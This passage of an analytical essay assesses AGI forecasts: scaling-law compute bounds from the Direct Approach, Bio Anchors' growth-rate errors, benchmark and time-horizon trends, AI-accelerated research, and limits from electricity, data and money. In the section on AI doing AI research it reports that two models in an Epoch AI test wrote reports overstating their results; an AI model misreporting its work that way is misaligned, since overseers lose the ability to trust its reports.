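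The refit deserves more trust than the 2022 constants because it agrees with DeepMind's two other methods. For a model of Chinchilla's size, all three give an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is also the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The 2022 constants give about 70.

Yet at Chinchilla's own size, the two sets of constants predict losses only 2% apart. That small difference grows to a factor of 200 in compute when the formula is extrapolated beyond the data to a model that could pass for a scientist. If $1 billion buys 10²⁷ FLOP, such a model would cost $1.3 quadrillion under the 2022 constants, more than ten years of world output, and $6 trillion under the refit.

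Both cost estimates assume 2022 algorithms. If better algorithms have since cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the costs fall to about $8 trillion and $36 billion. Companies already invest enough in AI each year to pay the lower cost, but not the higher one. Nobody knows whether these efficiency gains still apply to a model whose loss is so close to the lowest possible value.

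The error matters less for dates. A factor of 200 shifts the date by only two years and four months if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, but by 13 years if growth comes only from cheaper chips, at 1.5 times a year.

### Guesses about the judge

The slowdown and the length of text are even more uncertain than the constants. Barnett and Besiroglu had not measured either, so they asked their colleagues at Epoch AI for estimates and averaged them. For the slowdown, they used a distribution with 15% of the probability below 9.85 and 15% above 289. For the length, they used one with 15% below 3,129 tokens and 15% above 141,714.

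With the 2022 constants, halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute, and with the refit it takes about 50 times as much. Moving from one end of the slowdown range to the other therefore changes the 2022 answer by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and moving across the length range changes it by nearly eleven. The next table keeps the length at 10,000 tokens and varies only the judge.

| Slowdown | Largest gap (nats per token) | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
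|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 0.00018 | 1.5×10⁴⁴ FLOP | 2×10⁴⁰ FLOP |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 5×10³⁷ FLOP | 5×10³⁴ FLOP |
| 50 | 0.0088 | 1.3×10³³ FLOP | 6×10³⁰ FLOP |
| 250 | 0.044 | 4×10²⁸ FLOP | 7×10²⁶ FLOP |

An experiment could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Liu made a rough estimate from an existing game, "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players saw about 30 to 50 tokens and guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time, which means they gained about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Under the 2022 law, a perfect judge would have gained 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so the slowdown is 5 to 14, at the low end of what Epoch AI's staff expected. This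 is weak evidence, because the game mixed models from several companies and Liu had a good compute estimate only for GPT-4. But it suggests that people are better judges than the example assumes, which would raise the limit.

Liu then calculated that a GPT-style model able to write a convincing 4,000-word paper would need two billion times GPT-4's computation and cost about 200 years of world GDP. Liu concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT. The exponents from the refit reduce the cost to about ten years of world GDP, which is still unaffordable without better algorithms or cheaper chips.

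Barnett and Besiroglu combined their two ranges into a distribution for the compute needed. It was so wide that some of it lay below 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already used without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu shifted probability towards higher values. They describe the distribution as "technically a (soft) upper bound". Epoch AI explains that the compute needed should not exceed the bound for a given set of parameters, but could be lower, because somebody may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than training a large model to copy people.

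To forecast a date, Epoch AI then turned the bound into a best estimate. It moved every value towards 10²⁵ by two-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so that a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP became 10³⁵. It reasoned that the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as deep learning of this kind remained the main approach. That seems reasonable, but that fraction does not come from the theory. With projections for spending, chips and algorithms added, the median date for transformative AI was 2029. Epoch AI also warned readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view.

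Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how much the forecast depended on the guesses. In the version it used, the median moved from 2033 to 2076 if the judge was only two to five times slower than a perfect one, and from 2033 to 2057 if the required length was ten times greater. In a separate version of the model, the refitted constants lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

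One critic complained that Barnett's forecasts started from assumptions suited to an upper bound but treated the result as a best guess. The critic expected developers to find something more efficient than imitation, and thought a requirement of about 10,000 times GPT-4's computation was more plausible than the ten billion times implied by the peak of the distribution. Barnett answered that his own estimate was centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, which was lower than the published distribution because he had allowed for its being an upper bound. However, a reader who saw only the published distribution could easily mistake it for a best guess, as happened with Cotra's estimates.

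### Whether passing for human shows competence

This calculation assumes that a model indistinguishable from a competent person is also competent. Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and accepted that indistinguishability is sufficient for ability, though not necessary. A chess engine, for example, plays better than any person without playing like one. He described the result as a forecast of an upper bound on compute, conditional on the scaling law continuing to hold, and thought the paper should have made this clearer.

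The assumption is hard to fault for a perfect judge, who could identify a model's papers if they contained more bad reasoning than a scientist's. The slowdown makes the assumption much weaker. In the worked example, a perfect judge needs only 200 tokens to be 90% sure, and by the end of the 10,000 tokens the odds against the model would be about 10³⁸ to 1. The model passes because the human judge misses nearly all of this evidence, which could include a false step in a proof or a result that no experiment would give. A slower judge therefore lowers the compute limit but also makes passing weaker evidence of ability.

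Without any slowdown, the limit rises to between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about as high as the estimates for repeating evolution. The true requirement could be far lower, since many differences between a model's writing and a person's, such as using slightly too many commas, have nothing to do with competence. The formula can't separate these harmless differences from serious ones because it adds them all together in one number.

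Sempere also doubted that people simply learn more slowly than a perfect judge. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it, and real judges sometimes take evidence for one author as evidence for the other. A model might also write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The judge would then go from unsure to certain immediately, so the average gap would poorly predict how long the model could pass as human.

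Papers are also an odd measure of science. Several readers of *a proposed method for forecasting ai*, where Barnett introduced the method, pointed out that papers leave out some of the work. Scientists have to observe the world, and a model that has only read about experiments may not be able to predict the result of a new one. The equations that describe nature are often short but can take years to find, so the length of a text may be a poor guide to the length of the reasoning behind it. Significant papers also go beyond all earlier ones, while a model could imitate the literature well by restating it. Barnett agreed with much of this. He said he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts, and that the economic effects would need a separate argument.

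### What the floor measures

Reading the gap as a distance from human text also assumes that E is the entropy of human text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it should be, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it that way. A critic of Barnett's post objected that E is only the lowest loss a particular architecture can approach with a particular training method and data. Barnett replied that E would equal the entropy for a sufficiently flexible model, but granted that the models used to fit the formula probably would not reach the entropy of English, partly because they can consider only a limited length of text.

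Recent measurements support the critic. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four open models progressively more of a text and measured how well they predicted what came next. On web pages, the error was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, while on poetry it seemed to level off. The entropy of a text therefore depends on how far back the predictor can look, and the researchers can't rule out that it eventually falls to zero for some kinds of text.

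A judge reading a 10,000-token paper (about 45,000 characters) can notice when the last page contradicts the first. But the formula may include that kind of error in the irreducible term if the models it describes could not use text from that far back. If so, the true gap is larger than L − E and the calculated limit is too low.

Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, more than three times the gap of 0.0088 nats. If the true entropy is 0.03 below the fitted value, a model that should pass for 10,000 tokens according to the formula will fail after about 2,300. If the true entropy is 1.69, as the 2022 constants imply, but the refit is right about the lowest loss these models can reach, the judge will always catch them within about 700 tokens, however much compute developers add.

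Other estimates of the entropy of English don't settle the matter. Liu converts the 2022 value of E to 0.54 bits per character and compares it with estimates from guessing games and text-compression programs, most of which are near 0.8. Nearly all of those estimates are upper limits on the entropy, so they are consistent with 0.54 but also with 0.3.

### Extending the law beyond the data

DeepMind's second method, which compared models at fixed budgets, used runs of up to 3×10²¹ FLOP. The refitted answer to the worked example is more than nine orders of magnitude higher than that, and the original answer is nearly twelve orders of magnitude higher. Some results support extending the law a long way. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that the reducible part of the loss kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic axes even where it was much smaller than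 the irreducible part. But the researchers could draw that line only after subtracting the irreducible part, which they had estimated from the same kind of data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed DeepMind's advice on how to divide computation between model size and text, but that advice can be right even when the predicted loss is slightly wrong, and a slight error in the loss is enough to change the answer here.

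The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it predicts that extra parameters reduce the loss by the same amount however much text the model has read. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing size and data together helps more than the formula allows. When fitted to small runs, the formula mispredicted the loss of the largest runs by an average of 2.5% in one data set and 5.2% in the other. In the second data set, those runs used only about ten times as much computation as the biggest in the main set. The paper's own formula, which raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, reduced the errors to 2.3% and 0.7%, but both are still larger than the gap in the worked example, which is about 0.5% of the loss.

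The formula also depends on an unlimited supply of new text. DeepMind trained its models without repeating any text, because its collection was larger than any of them needed. With the refitted constants, the example requires 2,500 times as many tokens as Chinchilla used, and with the 2022 constants it requires 290,000 times as many. A larger model would need fewer tokens, but even an infinitely large one would need about 500 trillion, because with fewer the data term alone would exceed 0.0088. It is doubtful that so much suitable human writing exists. The law was also fitted to internet text, so it may not describe how models learn from scientific papers.

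These errors affect the limit in different directions. Better algorithms would lower it, as would the discovery that much of the gap is harmless, while long-range patterns in text, good judges and a shortage of data would raise it. The calculation does show that imitating people over long texts takes a lot of computation under this law, since every doubling of the length requires 50 to 90 times as much. But 10³³ and 6×10³⁰ both depend on several guessed inputs, so a planner couldn't rely on either as a ceiling.

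### Beyond imitation

The Direct Approach estimates the compute needed to train a model that writes like a person, but a model that learned only to do this might not become much more capable than people. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies the future of AI, expects the progress of models that only predict human text to slow somewhere near the level of the best human work. These models have become better at explaining physics or writing poetry by getting closer to what people write, and beyond that level there is nothing left to copy. Some forecasters argue that an AI that approaches human ability quickly will soon surpass it, because human ability is not a special point for machines, but he thinks this is a mistake for models that only predict human text.

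This doesn't follow from the goal of prediction alone. A perfect predictor of human text would have abilities that no person has. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a sentence that states the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. To predict how it ends, a model has to do the division. He thinks real networks would nearly always fail, because they do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. His claim is therefore about models that people could build. Even if he is right, they could still be superhuman in other ways, since they can work much faster than people and know about far more subjects.

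A plateau near human level would not by itself keep imitation from reaching AGI, but imitation would have difficulty reaching the top of the human range. The Einstein Test requires a theory that nobody had yet written down, whereas a good imitation of the physics papers of 1911 would mostly resemble ordinary physics papers.

Reinforcement learning has changed this because it rewards a model for being right, whether or not a person would have written the same thing. Cotton-Barratt expected that such training could take models past human performance where success is easy to measure, as in chess. That has since happened in parts of mathematics. OpenAI's AI had no human proof to copy when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and nobody had used 10³³ FLOP, which at today's prices would cost more than the world produces in a year. The limit calculated from imitation was much too high, at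 least in this field.

As a result, the loss on human text has become a worse measure of progress. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers may develop ways of reasoning that no person would use. These would make it better at the work but also easier to tell from a person. The Direct Approach also no longer describes the route developers are following, and nobody has a comparable formula for predicting general ability from spending on reinforcement learning.

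Cotton-Barratt was less hopeful about open-ended goals, such as building a company that makes a lot of money. Each attempt takes years and the reasons for success are hard to identify, so reinforcement learning has little useful feedback. For these goals, models still depend heavily on what they have learned from human writing, so much of his argument for a plateau still applies.

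## How far scaling has come and whether it can continue

The argument from scaling rests on a forecast, and one way to judge it is to see how an earlier, similar forecast turned out. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report assumed that deep learning would reach AGI once developers had enough computation, and calculated when they would have it. Her forecast can now be compared with six years of results.

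### Bio Anchors after six years

Cotra estimated how much computation AGI requires and how quickly the supply would grow. Nobody could measure the requirement, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. The highest was the computation needed to repeat evolution. Lower ones started from the computing capacity of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years. She projected that the supply would grow from about 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-3, as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and algorithms improved, and that it would reach the requirement in the 2050s.

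That date now looks about 20 years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander traces the error to the growth rates, using John Crox's 2025 comparison with Epoch AI's data.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

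Physical computation grew somewhat faster than Cotra expected, partly because companies lengthened their training runs, which she had not accounted for. But her estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. She based it mainly on one paper, which found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3 because she thought researchers would improve faster on a simple benchmark than on something as broad as AGI. Later research found that the pace differs by a factor of ten between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

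Such differences in growth rate compound. The level Cotra thought AGI would need is about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, which takes 22 years to reach at 3.6 times a year and less than 12 years at 10.7. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median date of 2043. With the measured growth rates, the median becomes 2030. The choice of anchors mattered much less because the high and low ones roughly cancel, and Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain planning over hours or days barely changes the answer.

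Some critics had questioned the growth rates in Cotra's model. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on just one or two of them, and that Cotra had taken one from a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought the forecast was overconfident because the model used single values for these rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

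Cotra's mistake was therefore about speed. Developers covered about six of the 12 orders of magnitude in six years, and no obstacle stopped them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, but none did. This supports the second premise, but only for the orders of magnitude already covered. Nobody has tested Cotra's estimate of what AGI requires, and the first six years would have looked the same if it were too low by a factor of a million.

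### Benchmarks and time horizons

A single test can't be used to compare models once they all score close to 100%, so Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on this index rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

| Release | Model | Index |
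|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, a reasoning model | 137 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, not a reasoning model | 138 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The last score comes from the 11 November issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. A line fitted to the reasoning models up to June 2026 predicts 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the very top of the range. One model can't establish a new trend, but there is no slowdown in these figures.

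Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argued that scaling was reaching diminishing returns. He fitted a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, and treated 90% as a stand-in for AGI. He calculated that beyond about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times more computation would add less than one percentage point. But a score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten, however much the models improve. He also estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP was enough to reach 90%, yet models trained with that much computation were not AGI. The record on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 20 points since he wrote the paper.

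METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

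Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by METR's update of 20 November 2026, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they could do was doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or growing roughly tenfold a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

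The longest horizons are also the least certain. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its task set, last expanded in January (METR, 2026), had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. *METR Time Horizons* noted that horizons for 50% and 80% success, which used to grow together, had begun to diverge, possibly because of noise in the 50% figures.

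Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for them than a two-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the earlier part of the trend less impressive and the growth since 2025 more impressive, because the recent gains came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

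### Results in mathematics and at work

Some results from 2026 don't depend on anyone's choice of benchmark. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, was found with Anthropic's Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone could verify it extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Genewein and colleagues also report a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

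In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n to the power 2.25 operations, and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

These results show that models built by the present route have surpassed the best human work on some problems that require new ideas. They are weaker evidence about AGI in Hassabis's sense, because a computer can often check a proof, and models do worse when people have to judge the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI staff do in their jobs, and none met the standard expected of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's own index. METR likewise found that agents'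 performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

### AI doing AI research

AI research is the work that matters most for models to speed up, because faster research would bring the remaining advances sooner. Models have done badly in direct tests of this ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did not fully solve the task even though they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers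 were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

At Anthropic, though, AI seems to have sped up research a great deal. The company gave METR access to internal data and staff, and METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speedup. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

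Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case depends largely on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the released models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

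If the figure of two is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this is because effective compute is the product of computation and algorithms, and AI has so far sped up only the algorithms. At the measured rates, computation grows 3.6 times a year and algorithms improve 3.0 times, so effective compute grows 10.8 times. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing about 117 times a year (10.8 squared), so algorithms have to improve 32 times a year instead of three. On the same scale, that is 3.2 times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2 to 3.

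Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, speeding up algorithms 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about 12 times as much done. The agreement is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the squaring comes from a very simple economic model.

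METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small experiment that doesn't rely on people's impressions. It randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released four months later, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, and it didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

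The failed tests are compatible with the company's faster progress. Most efficiency gains come from many small improvements that researchers can measure. Speeding up a program is this kind of work, but inventing a whole training method is not. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A company can therefore improve its current methods much faster while still depending on people to invent new ones.

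### How much came from scale

The second premise is that scaling is a route to AGI, so progress in language models is evidence for it only to the extent that scaling caused that progress. On a logarithmic scale, about 54% of the measured growth in effective compute came from more physical computation and about 46% from better algorithms, most of them small improvements.

Reasoning training was a larger advance. If ordinary models had kept improving at their earlier rate, the record on Epoch AI's index would have been about 144 in June 2026 instead of 162. This gap is almost as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5, the biggest model OpenAI had pretrained by then, scored only one point more than o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months earlier. The comparison is slightly unfair to pretraining, since companies moved money and researchers away from it once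 reasoning worked. In an April report, Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four measures, including METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. It says some of the other measures showed it too, though software and mathematics tests suit reasoning models particularly well.

Alexander doesn't think reasoning training is the kind of paradigm shift that Yudkowsky predicted. Others do, because it changed how computation turns into ability. Without it, scaling the 2020 method would probably have kept working, but at less than half the speed. Progress from scaling the new method has also been gradual. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but he found that progress sped up without any very large jumps.

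An estimate of the route's cost must therefore include research as well as computation. It can't simply separate the two, because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and larger budgets pay for more experiments. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's recipe, which fixes a model's parameters after training, will not reach AGI without additions. They expect these additions to extend the present approach, not replace it. If they are right, and if companies can keep increasing the resources they put in, the history since 2020 is a reasonable guide to the next few years.

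### Computation, chips and electricity

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If the largest runs of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP, in line with that trend, four more years of growth at the same rate would bring them to about 2.6×10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. The estimates are two years old, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

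| Input | Largest run possible by 2030 | Room above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2×10²⁹ FLOP | 2.3 orders of magnitude |
| Chips | 9×10²⁹ FLOP | 3.0 orders of magnitude |
| Data, including images and video | 2×10³⁰ FLOP | 3.3 orders of magnitude |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3×10³¹ FLOP | 4.5 orders of magnitude |

On these figures, electricity runs short first, at almost exactly the point the trend reaches in late 2030. At the same growth rate, the trend would reach the estimated chip limit only about 13 months later. A later Epoch AI study for Google DeepMind, *AI in 2030*, again examined computation, power and data. According to Epoch AI's summary, the study found that each bottleneck is likely to be surmountable until 2030.

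None of these is a permanent limit, since companies can go on building power stations and chip factories after 2030, but they can't build them four times as fast every year. Genewein and colleagues also point out that as models grow, chips spend more of their time moving data to and from memory and to one another, so a cluster with twice as many chips may do less than twice as much useful work.

### Text and its substitutes

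High-quality human text should run out sooner than data in general. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust it later this decade. People produce new text far more slowly than models grow. There is more video and imagery, but people can't produce those fast enough to keep up either.

Models can write as much text as developers want, but training each generation on the unfiltered output of the last makes the models stop improving or get worse. Developers can avoid this by using computation to make the output better than what the model would normally produce. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model picks out the best attempts, and developers train the next model on those. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved at chess and Go in a similar way, without training on human games. Its network suggested promising moves, a search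 found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those next time. Simulated worlds are another source of training data, since a faster computer can produce more experience in them.

All of these substitutes turn a shortage of data into a need for more computation. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that data could slow progress without stopping it. That seems right for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Nobody has an equally good simulator of a company or a biology laboratory, so data for such work may run short well before 2030, whatever the total supply of tokens.

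### Money

Investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and money is the input whose growth is hardest to sustain. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. At that growth rate, it would pass $6 trillion in 2028 and reach about $39 trillion in 2030, a third of world output, so growth must slow before then. If companies could spend 5% of world output on AI, a very large share for one technology, spending would rise sixfold from today, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. Chips that improve by a factor of 1.5 a year would add another 0.7 orders of magnitude by the end of 2030.

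The largest training runs could still grow faster than that for a while. They use only a minority of developers' computation, and a $40 billion run in 2030 would be a small part of a $6 trillion industry. But developers would have to take the extra computation from experiments or paying customers.

How much money investors will provide depends on revenue. The total revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Growth has slowed since. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, after growing 144% the quarter before, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7 times a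 year. OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months, at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

Together the two companies earn about $120 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what the industry invests. Other companies earn money from AI too, so the gap is smaller than this suggests. Still, another tenfold increase in investment would need either several more years of very fast revenue growth or investors willing to wait a long time for returns.

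### Returns to reinforcement learning

Ord expected reinforcement learning to stop growing so quickly once it was no longer a small part of the total computation used for training. Genewein and colleagues report that the training after pretraining, much of it reinforcement learning, has begun to use as much computation as pretraining or more, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

Growth of fourfold a year would amount to 2.4 orders of magnitude by the end of 2030. Ord's rough guess was that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes six orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning, so this growth would provide less than half of such a gain. If a newer method doubles the return, as in the experiments Epoch AI cited in reply, the same growth would provide about four-fifths of the gain. In pretraining, where the gain took two orders of magnitude, it would provide slightly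 more than the full gain.

*METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computation. Reinforcement learning has now reached that share, but neither the time horizons nor Epoch AI's index has slowed. Better algorithms may have increased the gains from a given amount of computation, or AI may be finding improvements fast enough to hide the growing amount of computation needed. Ord's estimate assumes that the method stays the same, but it has changed.

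It is uncertain whether algorithms can keep improving, because research tends to get harder. Economists found that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues note that a company with capable artificial researchers could run 18 times as many after little more than a year of growth in effective compute. Those artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments and for others to make chips.

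### If growth slows around 2030

On these estimates, scaling could plausibly continue at its present pace until about 2030, though limits on funding may slow it a year or two earlier. If that growth ended, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year would change, though AGI might still be possible by this route.

Suppose someone is sure that scaling works and thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, the chance that AGI has arrived rises by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 40% by the end of 2030. If spending stops growing after that but chips and algorithms keep improving at today's rates, the chance rises by 6.5 points a year. If algorithms also stop improving, it rises by 1.8 points a year. The chance reaches 50% at the end of 2031 with no slowdown, in mid-2032 if only spending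 levels off, and in 2036 if algorithms stall as well.

Algorithmic progress might well slow along with spending, because researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments. It might instead speed up if AI continues to do more of the research. The acceleration at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was a year ago, and it is the main reason a levelling-off in spending might delay AGI by only a year or so.

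The cause of a slowdown would also matter. If investors stopped paying while models still improved with every increase in computation, scaling would have proved too expensive to continue for the time being, and cheaper chips would eventually allow it to resume. If models stopped improving even as computation grew, that would suggest an obstacle, and people would have to consider it less likely that scaling can lead to AGI at all. Scores on tests with checkable answers might not reveal the difference, since they could keep rising while models made no progress on work that needs judgment.

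AI would keep spreading in either case, because the cost of doing the same work would keep falling. Work that only a few laboratories could afford in 2030 would become affordable for small companies and individuals during the following decade, even if models never became more capable.

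## Abilities that language models are said to lack

Companies can probably keep scaling for several more years, but this won't lead to AGI if language models lack a necessary ability that more computation doesn't supply. Critics most often say that the models lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to learn after training has ended, pick up new tasks from a few examples, and stay reliable over long jobs. If a weakness shrinks as models grow, it is probably not an obstacle. If it shrinks only after researchers change the method, scaling alone wasn't enough, but scaling combined with the new method was. The weaknesses most likely to be obstacles are those that have persisted despite both larger models and changes in method.

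### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun considers language models useful but thinks they will never reach real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He left Meta after 12 years running its AI research and founded AMI, a company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves by observing it.

LeCun's best-known argument compares a large language model with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which adds up to about 115 terabytes. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each, or 90 terabytes. That is close to all the useful public text, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes, so by his estimate the child has taken in as much data through the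 eyes as the model has from text.

The two totals are about equal, so the calculation shows that models and children learn from different kinds of data, but not that models have too little. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much a learner can get out of data, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, while text contains the conclusions of people who have already studied the world. After taking in 100 terabytes of visual data, a child can stack blocks but can't do algebra. People blind from birth still develop human intelligence, so AGI doesn't need sight in particular, though blind children do learn about objects through touch and movement.

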